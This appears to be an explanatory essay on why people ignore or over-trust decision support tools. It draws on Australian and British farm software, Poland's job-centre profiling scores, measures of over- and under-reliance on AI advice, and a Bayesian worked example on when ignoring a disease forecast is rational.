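# Why advice is ignored or trusted too much: farm decision tools and human review of AI recommendations

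## Accepting, rejecting and checking a recommendation

A decision support tool is software that analyses a situation and suggests or compares actions, leaving the choice to a person. Researchers have built such tools for farmers since the 1970s. Doctors, lenders, judges and recruiters now use similar tools, many of them based on artificial intelligence (AI). The hope is that a person and a tool will make better decisions together than either would alone. Whether they do depends on how the person handles the recommendation, and people can go wrong by ignoring good advice or following bad advice.

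A grower might have free access to a tool that forecasts crop disease from the local weather and suggests when to spray, but never open it and keep spraying at her usual times. Most farmers don't use such tools. An official might have the job of checking the scores that a computer system gives to members of the public, and approve every one.

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups, using a score calculated from 24 items of data. The group determined what help a person could apply for. Staff could reject the computer's result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the system by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas. A later count was higher but still below 4 in 100.

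A reviewer is a person who can accept, change or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. An override is a decision the reviewer makes to replace the recommendation. The Polish clerks were reviewers. The grower could be one too, since she alone decides when to spray, but she stops before she sees a recommendation.

### Trust and reliance

The actions of the grower and the official don't show that she trusts software too little or that the official trusts it too much. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention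 only if circumstances allow. For example, operators may trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it is worth. Similarly, the grower may think the forecasts are excellent and still decide that entering her field records every week is more work than the forecasts are worth.

People can also rely on recommendations they don't much trust. In a Polish government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their day-to-day work, and 80% thought the system should change. Yet clerks let nearly all of its results stand, mostly because they lacked the time to consider each decision, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The figures don't measure trust directly, since a job centre could find the profiling useless without thinking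 it inaccurate, but they are some evidence against the idea that clerks approved the scores because they believed in them.

Experiments find only a loose link between people's stated willingness to rely on AI and how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said on a questionnaire that they were more inclined to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often (correlation 0.425). Questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice, so a survey of trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

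Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a source and how reliable the source is in the case at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. As an example of overtrust, they describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of distrust, they describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. The case at hand matters because a source's reliability can vary. A disease forecast might be right nine times in ten in an ordinary season but no better than a coin toss in a freak one. A grower who based her trust on its average accuracy would trust it too little in the ordinary season and too much in the freak one.

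An older vocabulary describes the behaviour without reference to attitudes. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, working at the Catholic University of America and at Honeywell, distinguished four ways in which people and automation come together:

- Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions.
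- Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little.
- Abuse happens when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance.

The grower's case is one of disuse if the tool would have helped her, and the official's is one of misuse if the scores are often wrong. Abuse concerns the people who designed the job, who appear in neither story. People can also disuse a tool without having any opinion of it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes of disuse not recognising that an automated alternative is available, and misjudging how much each alternative is worth to the person choosing.

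### The four outcomes of a review

Once a reviewer has a yes-or-no recommendation in front of them, only four things can happen.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct decision |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Discrimination, in the psychological sense, is the reviewer's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which is distinct from how often the reviewer accepts them. When there are more than two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation does not guarantee a right decision, because the reviewer can then choose another wrong option.

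Researchers disagree about whether a reviewer has over-relied on software when it recommends the same wrong answer the reviewer had already reached alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten took the traditional view and counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten counted only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, since agreement may be coincidental. The second approach is more logical because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already matches the advice.

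But the narrower definition requires a first answer for comparison, so the experimenter has to make people decide once alone and again after seeing the recommendation. Twenty of the 22 studies did this. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real decisions include no such first step, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. A clerk who opens a file with the score already on the screen has no earlier answer on record, so an observer can apply only the broader definition.

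Neither definition covers growers who never consult the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* explicitly assumes that the person consults the recommendation before deciding, and adds that reliance is hard to conceive of otherwise. That assumption is sensible for an experiment, where the advice appears on the participant's screen, but it means this kind of measurement leaves out the most common way of ignoring a farm tool.

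Using the table also requires knowing which recommendations were right. An experimenter knows this in a laboratory, but people at work often never find out, because they see only the result of the option they chose. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in lending, where a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. Similarly, a grower who has sprayed a field cannot tell whether the disease would have come without spraying.

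### Three reviewers with the same tool

A worked example shows why the four outcomes need separate counts. A tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Reviewer A accepts all 100, Reviewer B accepts 80 picked at random, and Reviewer C accepts only the 80 that are right. B's figures are averages over many batches of 100.

| Reviewer | Accepted | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct decisions |
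|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

B and C have the same acceptance rate, but their totals of correct decisions differ by 32. A manager who knew only that both had overridden a fifth of the recommendations could not tell the useless reviewer from the perfect one. The gap would be even wider if a reviewer accepted 80 recommendations and rejected only correct ones, which would give 60 correct decisions. Jakubik and colleagues make the same point with a tool that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The share of correct decisions can then be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

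B's failure is instructive because B's general opinion of the tool could be faultless. B may believe, correctly, that it is right four times in five, and accept four recommendations in five to match. Without some way of telling which ones are wrong, that policy throws away 16 good recommendations to catch 4 bad ones. If a share *p* of recommendations is right and a reviewer accepts a share *a* of them at random, the expected share of correct decisions is

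*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

For B this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Whenever *p* is above one half, the total rises with *a*, so a reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones does best by accepting all of them. Persuading B to behave like A would add 12 correct decisions per hundred without making B any better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy alone can mislead, because a change to the review can raise it simply by getting people to accept more recommendations.

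Reviewer A, for their part, adds nothing to the tool, and the organisation could have saved the salary. What a reviewer adds follows from the table. The tool alone would get every right recommendation right, including those that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer gains the wrong ones rejected and loses the right ones rejected. So, on a yes-or-no decision,

reviewer's contribution = wrong recommendations rejected − right recommendations rejected.

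The difference is zero for A, 4 − 16 = −12 for B, and 20 for C. A person can be useful without matching C. Someone who rejects 15 recommendations, 10 of them wrong and 5 right, ends with 85 correct decisions and beats the tool alone, while still accepting 10 errors. Schoeffer and colleagues call this complementarity, where the final decisions are better than they would have been without the person. The sum treats every mistake as equally serious, which is often wrong because a needless spray and a lost crop do not cost the same.

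The standard measure of discrimination comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. It compares the share of wrong items that a person corrects with the share of right items that the person needlessly changes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, use it in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. B rejects 20% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, and because the shares are equal, B shows no discrimination. The reviewer with 15 rejections catches 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejects about 6% of the right ones. A never rejects anything, so an observer can't tell whether A is unable to spot errors or spots them and lets them through. Peh and colleagues explain that a test has to count both shares, because scoring only the errors caught would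 reward people for suspecting everything.

Published experiments often report only part of this. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis examined, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance, even though the reviewers had selected studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate. Both errors need reporting because support that reduces one may increase the other. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw explanations written by a language model often agreed with its correct predictions but recovered least often from its incorrect ones. The differences between formats were not statistically significant, so the result is a reason to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, but it does not establish whether explanations help.

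An acceptance rate limits how many errors a reviewer can have caught. A reviewer who overrides 1 recommendation in 100 can have caught at most 1 error per 100 recommendations. In the early period, the Polish clerks overrode just under 1 score in 100, so if more than 2 in 100 were wrong, they let most of the errors through, however skilled they were. Nobody seems to have known how often the scores were wrong, and it is not obvious how they could have found out.

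### What farming can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on AI advice comes from people with little at stake. In 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies the participants were novices, and half of the studies listed the recruits or the tasks as a limitation. Farm decision tools, by contrast, have a record of some fifty years, and they concern decisions about real crops and money, made by people who know their own fields. Most importantly, a farmer can usually ignore the tool without asking permission. When many farmers do so, that is evidence about the tool and how well it fits their work, although someone still has to find out whether they judged it worthless, found it too much trouble or had never heard of it.

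Farmers' freedom not to use a tool also limits the comparison. The Polish clerks could reject a particular result but had to use the system. Farmers stop using a bad tool, while office staff go on approving results from a bad compulsory system, so heavy use is much weaker evidence of quality in an office than on a farm. The farm research also covers most fully the decision whether to consult a tool at all, which many reviewers of AI never get to make.

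Farmers also have a personal stake in the outcome, because a grower who follows a bad forecast loses part of her own crop. When a Polish clerk approved a wrong profile, the unemployed person lost access to help, while the clerk worried mainly about how a supervisor would react to an override. This difference affects whether a reviewer can be said to trust a system, because Lee and See limit trust to situations where a person depends on the system for a goal of their own. A clerk whose goal is to get through the day's files without a reprimand can approve every score without having an opinion on whether the scores are any good. The difference is one of degree, since some reviewers, such as doctors who answer for a diagnosis, have a stake more like the grower's than the clerk's.

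## Why farmers left decision tools unused

Early computer models for farm management left the farmer little to decide. They came from operations research, which uses mathematics to find the best way to run an organisation. Experts used the models to work out the best action for a client. A 1965 survey of the methods described the aim as "to substitute formal analysis for intuitive judgments". By the 1970s clients had been ignoring such advice for thirty years, according to *In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management*, a 2005 paper by McCown, Hochman and Carberry from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO.

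Developers then took a more modest approach, giving managers the model so that they could try out alternatives and still make the choice themselves. A wheat grower could ask what would happen to her yield if she sowed three weeks later or halved the fertiliser, and "What if?" became the cliché of the field. The approach rested in theory on the work of Herbert Simon, a cognitive scientist who argued that people reason sensibly but have limited knowledge and attention, which a computer might extend. But most developers knew little of the theory and wanted an outlet for models they already believed in.

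In the late 1980s, Australian developers blamed slow progress on a shortage of farm computers, Hochman and Lilley recall in *Impact of simulation and decision support systems on sustainable agriculture*. That explanation failed, because by 2002 more than 75% of Australian grain growers owned and used computers and could choose from hundreds of tools, yet use of the tools had not grown. The figure for computer ownership and use comes from a single study by Hayman and Easdown, cited in *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers* (2002). Evidence on use of the tools themselves is less precise. *Context evaluation* cites a study of 400 mostly dryland wheat farmers in northern New South Wales, who generally rejected decision support programs or had not yet taken them up. According to *Computer Based Decision-making by Farmers and Advisors*, the software was integral to management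 on only a fraction of Australian family farms.

*Decision support tools for agriculture* (Rose, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 244 farmers face to face in seven areas of England and Wales. It found that 49% used some kind of tool to inform their decisions, under a definition that included paper guides. Only 28% named software among the tools they found most useful, compared with 22% for paper and 10% for phone apps. It also found 395 tools on offer in the UK, while the farmers and 33 advisers together named 73 that they used.

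Even 49% may be too high. Fewer than a third of the 782 farmers the researchers reached agreed to take part, and people who like talking about farm management may also like tools for it. Rose and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, partly because their respondents made so little use of tools, but that doesn't show how much the farmers who declined used them. The survey also predates the current generation of AI tools, so its figure for apps in particular is a poor guide to app use today.

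### The cotton tools

Developers worked especially hard on decision tools for cotton. SIRATAC, a computer system for managing pests in Australian cotton, covered 1,100 hectares in 1980 and 48,000 in 1985. The area fell by a third the next year and recovered to 51,000 hectares in 1987. These figures come from *SIRATAC Database uses and Siratac Ltd. Developments*, a 1988 conference paper by Larsen, an employee of the company that ran the system. Larsen wrote that about a quarter of the industry was using SIRATAC at the time and that 35% had used it at some point. If both figures are shares of the same group, about two in seven of those who tried it had stopped.

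Opinions differed on whether SIRATAC was a success. *An investigation of SIRATAC's role in the Australian Cotton Industry* (1987), an inquiry for the Cotton Research Council, was meant to explain a "poor adoption rate" and covered the attitudes of users, past users and people who had never used the system. Larsen thought SIRATAC had given the whole industry a standard for good pest management, including growers who didn't subscribe, but he admitted that growers with long experience might do just as well without it.

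The planned successor never reached growers. Cotton Research & Development Corporation's *SIRATAC-PLUS*, the final report of a project to test the new version with leading users, records that it was not delivered in usable form for the 1989/90 season and was not going ahead. Farmers can hardly be said to have ignored a tool that was never finished, or one that worked but went out of date when a research grant ended. When Hochman and a colleague later asked people who had built Australian farm tools what mattered most, the proposition with the strongest support was that a tool needs a plan for delivery beyond its initial funding.

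CottonLOGIC, which took over parts of SIRATAC, did reach growers. Its developers gave it free to anyone in the industry who asked. *Enhancing Development, Support and Evaluation of Computerised Decision Support* counts 785 registered copies in December 1998 and 1,177 in September 2002. But registrations don't show how many people used the software. In *Farming systems models*, Carberry, Bange and colleagues repeat figures showing that about one in five cotton growers and consultants actively used it. They add that how people used it, and with what effect, was less clear.

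One in five is high use for a farm tool, though low for a free one. The figure can't be compared directly with SIRATAC's quarter, because Larsen did not say how he measured the industry. Still, CottonLOGIC was free while SIRATAC had to support itself, and use does not seem to have risen sharply. Carberry and colleagues point out that giving software away also removes the best evidence of whether anyone wants it.

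A review from inside the cotton industry was more positive. *SIRATAC and CottonLOGIC* (2002), by Hearn and Bange, covered two decades of these systems and concluded that the tools partly met a real demand and that people in the industry agreed they had influenced practice. Some of the evidence was anecdotal, and the review acknowledged failures and conflicts. Its conclusion is compatible with the usage figures, because a tool can change how an industry thinks about spraying even if most growers never run it. In the United States, two other well-funded cotton systems, COMAX and CALEX-Cotton, also failed to last.

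### Effort, timing and the working day

SIRATAC's users complained that entering data was complex and slow, so the company gave them a hand-held terminal that they could carry into the field and unload later. Developers can easily underestimate the effort a program takes to use because they already know it. *Involving Stakeholders in Agricultural Decision Support Systems*, a 2018 paper by Rose, Parker and colleagues based on 78 interviews and five focus groups, describes a livestock adviser in Devon who tried to teach 27 farmers to use a free package for planning nitrogen fertiliser. He thought most of them had forgotten how to use it by the evening of the first day. He ran another session, and within six hours they had forgotten again.

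Time spent on a decision tool is worth more on a large farm. Suppose a tool saves £2 per hectare each year and takes 30 hours to learn and run. The farmer saves about £33 for each hour spent on it on 500 hectares, and about £3 on 50 hectares. Real tools take longer when there are more fields to enter, so the gap would be smaller, but the large farm would still save more per hour. In the 2016 survey, larger farms were more likely to use a tool, even after Rose and colleagues allowed for the farmer's age, education and type of farm. A Welsh hill farmer with two hundred ewes told them it wasn't worth bothering, but that he might get something out of it if he had two thousand.

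Older farmers were also less likely to use the tools. The survey's coefficient implies that the odds of use fell by about a third for every additional ten years of age. The interviews suggest that discomfort with computers was part of the reason, but older farmers also have more experience to rely on and fewer seasons left to make learning a tool worthwhile.

Farmers use even an easy tool only when they need it. A farmer who worked with McCown's team, asked why more farmers didn't use decision support, replied that people need a doctor when they are sick and "not when you are travelling well enough". Farmers have little reason to look for help with routine work, but they do when something breaks down or an unfamiliar opportunity comes along. McCown and colleagues think that many farmers are dealing with some disruption much of the time, but it is rarely the same one. A farmer may worry about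 a new weed this year and a fertiliser price the next, so a tool that handles only one of these problems is useful now and then, and between uses she forgets how it works, as the Devon farmers did within hours.

A Scottish research team that hoped to sell a land-use planning tool also found satisfaction with existing methods when it commissioned a market survey in 1999. *Wither agricultural DSS?* (Matthews, Schwarz and colleagues, 2008) reports that the survey company sent out 175 questionnaires and received 61 replies (35%). Of the 61 respondents, 56 were very or fairly satisfied with the tools and resources they had. Those resources included personal judgement for 58 respondents and decision support software for three. Most respondents were land agents, estate managers or large organisations, which the team had chosen because it had already given up on selling to ordinary farmers. A satisfied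 grower who never sees the result of another plan may be doing less well than she thinks.

Many tools are also designed for use at a desk. Red-meat farmers in one of the British focus groups said that small farmers "make their money getting outside and getting stuck-in". Others described decisions they had to make on a hillside, or downloads so slow that they gave up in the field. One adviser pointed out that his iPhone wasn't waterproof. All 33 advisers interviewed regularly used some form of decision support, partly because they spend more time in offices than farmers do. They also get paid for technical decisions and can use what they learn about a tool with many clients.

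### The wrong question and someone else's model

Some tools didn't address the decision the farmer had to make. A nutrient program might give sound general advice without accounting for the slope or soil of a particular field. One arable farmer in Norfolk ran three farms with such different rainfall that he doubted how accurate any decision support system could be for all of them. Livestock advisers in Wales had a more basic problem, because some sheep farmers didn't know how many animals they had on the mountain and so had no number to enter. A tool can also give relevant advice too late, or provide a forecast that could not change the decision.

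A deeper objection is that farmers do not want a model to answer the question for them, even if it answers well. McCown and colleagues take this idea from Arie de Geus, a longtime manager at the oil company Shell who later worked on models. De Geus wrote that he had never met a decision maker who was prepared to accept somebody else's model of reality when its purpose was to make them take actions they would be responsible for. People, he said, "trust only their own understanding of their world as the basis for their actions". McCown and colleagues reviewed many explanations for the failure of farm tools and found none more plausible than this one.

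If de Geus is right, the "what if" tools shared the main fault of operations research, because the farmer made the final choice but still had to base it on the scientist's picture of the farm. McCown had earlier drawn a related distinction. As Rose and colleagues summarise it, farmers resist a system meant to replace their way of deciding, and are more likely to accept one offered as a tool. The Scottish market survey fits this distinction. When asked what they would find useful in planning software, 65% of respondents chose land-use plans on maps and 21% chose optimisation, where the computer finds the single best plan.

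De Geus's remark is one experienced manager's observation, and it goes too far as a general law, because people often act on other people's understanding. British advisers told Rose and colleagues that farmers increasingly hand technical decisions over to them. The Polish job-centre clerks also relied on understanding that wasn't their own whenever they let a score stand. De Geus did include a condition about responsibility, though, and the clerks did not bear the loss when a score was wrong. It seems safer to say that people who will bear the loss from a mistake want to be able to check the reasoning themselves or have someone they trust check it.

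CSIRO's FARMSCAPE project tried to answer this objection. From the early 1990s, its scientists worked with small groups of grain and cotton growers in north-east Australia, using APSIM, a program that simulates how crops, soil and weather interact over days and seasons. A scientist, rather than the farmers, ran the program, first setting it up with a farm's own soil measurements and local weather records. The scientist then simulated seasons the farmer remembered, so that the group could compare the results with what had happened. The farmers began asking "what if" questions only after this comparison. The scientist simulated each one, and the group argued over whether to believe the result, which usually led to another run.

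Carberry and colleagues describe a grower, Jamie Grant, who farmed without irrigation on the Jimbour plain in Queensland. One year the ground stayed wet until the middle of October, and he thought he had missed his chance to plant. The scientists ran simulations using his soil moisture and the current state of the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of air pressure over the Pacific that helps to forecast Australian rainfall. The simulated yields kept rising with later planting dates until the end of October. These results changed Grant's decision, with his own money at stake, and he averaged more than 7.5 tonnes a hectare, although a single good harvest can't show that the model was right.

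FARMSCAPE's farmers were not typical, and McCown and colleagues acknowledge that they had particular reasons to listen. The project began during unusually dry seasons, just as growers in the region were taking up cotton without irrigation, so they faced a lot of uncertainty. The team evaluated its work with polls, questionnaires and repeated interviews by an independent interviewer. These methods record what participants believed and what they said they changed, but cannot show what similar farmers would have done without the sessions. The approach also needed a scientist to be present, and in 2005 the team was still looking for a business that could provide such sessions at a workable cost.

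### Counting reasons

In a 2018 paper, Rose and colleagues reviewed 34 studies published between 1994 and 2014, from several sectors including health care and manufacturing. They chose studies that evaluated systems in active use from the user's side. They grouped the issues raised into 15 factors and counted how often each appeared as a reason for success or as a barrier. The table gives the four factors with the highest totals, and user-focused design, which came sixth.

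| Factor | Success factor | Barrier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability and interface design | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Fit to task and workflow | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Clear benefits to use | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Trust or confidence in the system | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| User-focused design | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The last column adds mentions of each factor as a reason for success to mentions of it as a barrier, so it is not a ranking of causes. Usability's 34 mentions match the number of papers only by coincidence. The order also depends on the column. Clear benefits come first among the reasons for success but well behind trust among the barriers.

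The way the studies were chosen probably explains part of that gap. The review covers only tools in active use, and a tool with no clear benefit soon loses its users. "No benefit" could therefore be the most common cause of failure and still hardly appear in the table. For the same reason, the review misses farmers who never heard of a tool. Mentions also depend on what researchers think to ask and what people find easy to describe. For example, it is much easier to complain about a confusing screen than to notice that a tool addresses a problem one doesn't have.

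The number of times users mention a problem also doesn't show how much it affected their use of the tool. If ten users complain about the interface but keep using the tool, while two stop because they find the advice irrelevant, the interface gets more mentions even though only the irrelevant advice made anyone stop. To compare causes properly, researchers would have to change one of them, for example by giving some farmers a simpler version of the same tool, and count how many farmers with each version were still using it several seasons later.

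Rose and colleagues had already said in 2016 that they could not compare the importance of their factors quantitatively. Their two papers also draw on the same 78 interviews, with 45 farmers and 33 advisers in Norfolk, Devon and North Wales, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sets of interviews would be. Interview answers also do not always match what farmers do. Interviewees thought that dairy farms, which produce a lot of data, needed tools more than hill farms did, but in the survey, dairy farmers were significantly less likely than cereal farmers to use one.

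### Tools that farmers use because they must

The most widely used nutrient software in the British study was also among the most disliked. One adviser called it "a beast" and said he hadn't met many people who got on with it. Another sometimes wanted to throw it out of the window, but kept it because having it ready for an inspection "takes a lot of weight off". By the counts in the table, this tool should have failed, but Rose and colleagues conclude that help with legal or market requirements seemed to outweigh many other factors.

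Matthews and colleagues saw the same pattern in earlier tools. Careful fertiliser planning can save a farmer money as well as reduce pollution, but in the UK nutrient tools spread significantly only inside Nitrate Vulnerable Zones. These areas have special rules to protect water from fertiliser and manure, and farmers faced financial penalties for breaking them.

Subsidies did less to get tools used. They helped pay for the software, but farmers still had to find the time to use it. Some Welsh farmers said they would not have bought their software without a grant, but a large proportion of the farmers who had bought tools with grants covering 80% or 100% of the price were not using them regularly.

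Penalties therefore look like a quick way to raise use, and Rose and colleagues say so, although they call compulsion draconian. But a farmer can use a tool without relying on it, for example by filling in a nutrient plan for the inspector and then spreading fertiliser exactly as before. A regulator who only counted users would still see this as a success. Some interviewees wondered whether such tools "made you any better", while agreeing that they were very good for traceability.

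### Learning the rule and dropping the tool

FARMSCAPE's farmers lost access to the simulator when the project ended, but many of them kept an idea about soil water, which a usage chart would not show. The scientists had explained it as a leaky bucket. Soil can hold only so much water, rain fills it, and crops, evaporation and drainage empty it. A farmer who knows the size of the bucket and how full it is can estimate how long a crop will last without rain. Some farmers became so keen on this that they built or borrowed rigs for taking soil cores and bought ovens and balances to measure the water in them, and they later invented shortcuts.

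Ten years after the project, one farmer no longer needed the program because he could apply its lesson himself with a quick check of the soil. He told an interviewer about a season when he had 30 centimetres of moist soil and his neighbours were fertilising and ploughing, ready to plant. He refused to plant sorghum until he had at least 60 to 70 centimetres, and he wanted more for cotton. He said it was nice to make a decision like that and walk away confident that "it's been calculated".

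Some farmers stopped using a tool because they had learned what they needed from it, and this happened often enough that disuse is not reliable evidence of failure. Matthews and colleagues describe farm tools that did calculations too complex to learn from experience, which users often discarded once they had absorbed the knowledge in them. *The Cumulative Tradition of Decision Support Systems Research* (Ingram, 2022) reviews the Australian literature and finds growing agreement that the tools served more for learning than for routine decisions, and that people stopped using them once they had "learnt the principles". *An ecology of a DSS* (2002) found that WHEATMAN, a program for winter cropping decisions, also had a significant impact on many advisers. The people who stopped using SIRATAC may therefore have included both those it disappointed and those who had learned what they needed,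 and the percentages can't separate the two groups.

The theory is also convenient for developers, who can say of any abandoned tool that farmers stopped using it because they had learned what it taught. Unless someone checks, that claim can't be proved wrong. A fair check would compare former users with similar farmers who never had the tool, to see whether the former users now decide differently and whether their crops do better. The farmer with the soil-water rule says he now decides differently, but the interview doesn't cover how his yields compared with those of the neighbours who went ahead.

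Some lessons from a decision tool stay valid longer than others. The amount of water a soil can hold changes slowly, so a rule based on it may work for decades. Pest control rules need updating more often. SIRATAC's staff recalculated each chemical's effectiveness every season, looked for signs of decline and updated the program to match. A grower who learned its spraying rules in 1983 and then stopped using the program would have missed every later correction, perhaps without knowing that the rules had changed.

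### Whether involving farmers in design helps

Researchers most often propose solving this by involving farmers in building the tools. The Devon adviser did this after he gave up on the nitrogen package. He made his own version in a spreadsheet, took it to local farms and asked people to try to break it. At their request, he changed the units, made mistakes easier to undo, let the spreadsheet handle several fields at once and set up a telephone helpline. One person pointed out a missing decimal point. The adviser said most farmers could then master the spreadsheet within ten minutes and go straight back to it after three months away.

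That is a large improvement on half a day's memory, but the assessment came from the tool's designer, and Rose and colleagues spoke to him before the tool had spread widely. They also cite a hospital example, in which developers studied how intensive-care staff prescribed antibiotics and built a system that made the task much faster. Staff soon adopted it, but they prescribe every day, so they don't have the problem of occasional use that affects many farm tools.

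There is little evidence from farms on whether involving farmers in a tool's design makes them more likely to use it. One team worked with Devon farmers and set out six stages for bringing farmers' knowledge into design, but did not check whether the process increased use. The developers of a vineyard tool in Italy consulted potential users, who said they were likely to use it, but the published account does not report whether they did. In Australia, dairy farmers entered their own data into planning software at workshops, saw their criticisms acted on, and felt the process was partly theirs. Later research suggested that contact with them had not continued for long. A few studies do link involvement to use, and Rose and colleagues call the lack of long-term follow-up the major caveat of their own paper.

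The effect of involving farmers is also hard to isolate. A team that visits farms for two years is probably better funded and more committed than one that doesn't, and the farmers who attend its workshops are probably keener than their neighbours. Many teams never involve farmers this much. Farm tools in the UK often come from small groups of university scientists, whose careers depend more on publications than on whether anyone uses the software.

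McCown and colleagues doubt that asking farmers to help build a scientific product solves the right problem, because they think it still treats the product as the goal. They would rather have scientists join farmers in planning the farm and use the model to answer questions that come up. If bad design keeps farmers away, a tool they helped design should keep its users, but if farmers need help only occasionally and quickly learn what they need, most will stop using even a tool they like. The one long-running case here, Yield Prophet, favours the second explanation. CSIRO developed this forecasting service with a farmers' group, yet most growers use it for only a year or two, which Hochman and Lilley attribute partly to a preference for intuition over analysis.

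## When ignoring a recommendation is the right choice

Some growers who ignore an accurate forecast are right to do so. A forecast is worth consulting only if it could change what the grower does. That depends partly on its accuracy, but also on how likely she already thought the disease was and what each kind of mistake would cost her. Yuen and Hughes (2002), in *Bayesian analysis of plant disease prediction*, concluded that when a disease is extremely common or extremely rare, a forecast may not shift its probability enough to change what the grower does. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who doubts an AI system's answer.

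### When a forecast can change the decision

Suppose that spraying a field costs 40 and prevents a loss of 200 if the disease arrives. A grower who doesn't spray loses, on average, 200 times the probability of disease. That equals the cost of spraying when the probability is 40/200, or 0.2. This is her action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting costs less on average than waiting. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* applies the same rule in public health, comparing the probability of an outbreak with the cost of prevention divided by the loss from doing nothing.

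Before she looks at the forecast, the grower has some idea of the risk, her prior probability, perhaps from past seasons or nearby farms. The forecast gives either a warning or an all-clear, and two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of fields needing treatment that get a warning. Specificity is the share of fields not needing treatment that get an all-clear. Suppose both are 0.8.

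Suppose a disease strikes 5% of fields, and a tool gives a warning for 80% of diseased fields and 20% of healthy ones. Of 1,000 fields, 50 will have the disease, and 40 of those will get a warning. But so will 190 of the 950 healthy fields, so only 40 of the 230 warnings, or 17%, will be right. A warning therefore raises the estimated chance of disease from 5% to 17%. If spraying is worthwhile for a grower only when that chance is above 20%, she still shouldn't spray.

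Bayes's theorem is the general rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The theorem then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the forecast = odds before the forecast × likelihood ratio.

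A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is when a condition holds than when it does not. For a warning, it is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a warning multiplies the odds of disease by four. For an all-clear, it is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, here 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so an all-clear divides the odds by four.

The table shows the results for three growers with different priors. "Ignore" means doing whatever is cheaper, judging by the prior alone, and "obey" means spraying after every warning and never after an all-clear.

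| Prior | After a warning | After an all-clear | Average cost: ignore | Average cost: obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 40.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 40.0 | 46.4 |

The forecast is right four times in five and nearly halves the middle grower's costs. But for the growers with prior risks of 0.05 and 0.6, following it costs more than ignoring it. The grower with a prior risk of 0.6 should spray even after an all-clear, because her risk is still 0.27.

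The program can change a grower's decision only by moving her odds across the threshold of 0.25. A warning multiplies her odds by 4, so it can lift them over the threshold only if they start above 0.25/4, a probability of about 0.06. An all-clear multiplies them by 0.25, so it can bring them below the threshold only if they start under 0.25/0.25 = 1, a probability of 0.5. If her prior probability is outside this range, neither message would change her decision, so she loses nothing by not using the program.

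### How rare is too rare

In *Are Bayesian approaches useful in plant pathology?* (2004), Yuen and Mila consider a forecast with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. A warning raises the probability of a pest outbreak from 0.1 to 0.5, and an all-clear lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5. They doubt that such a forecast would help with rare or common pests. But whether it helps depends on the probability above which a grower sprays. A grower who sprays above 0.2 would act on a warning that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

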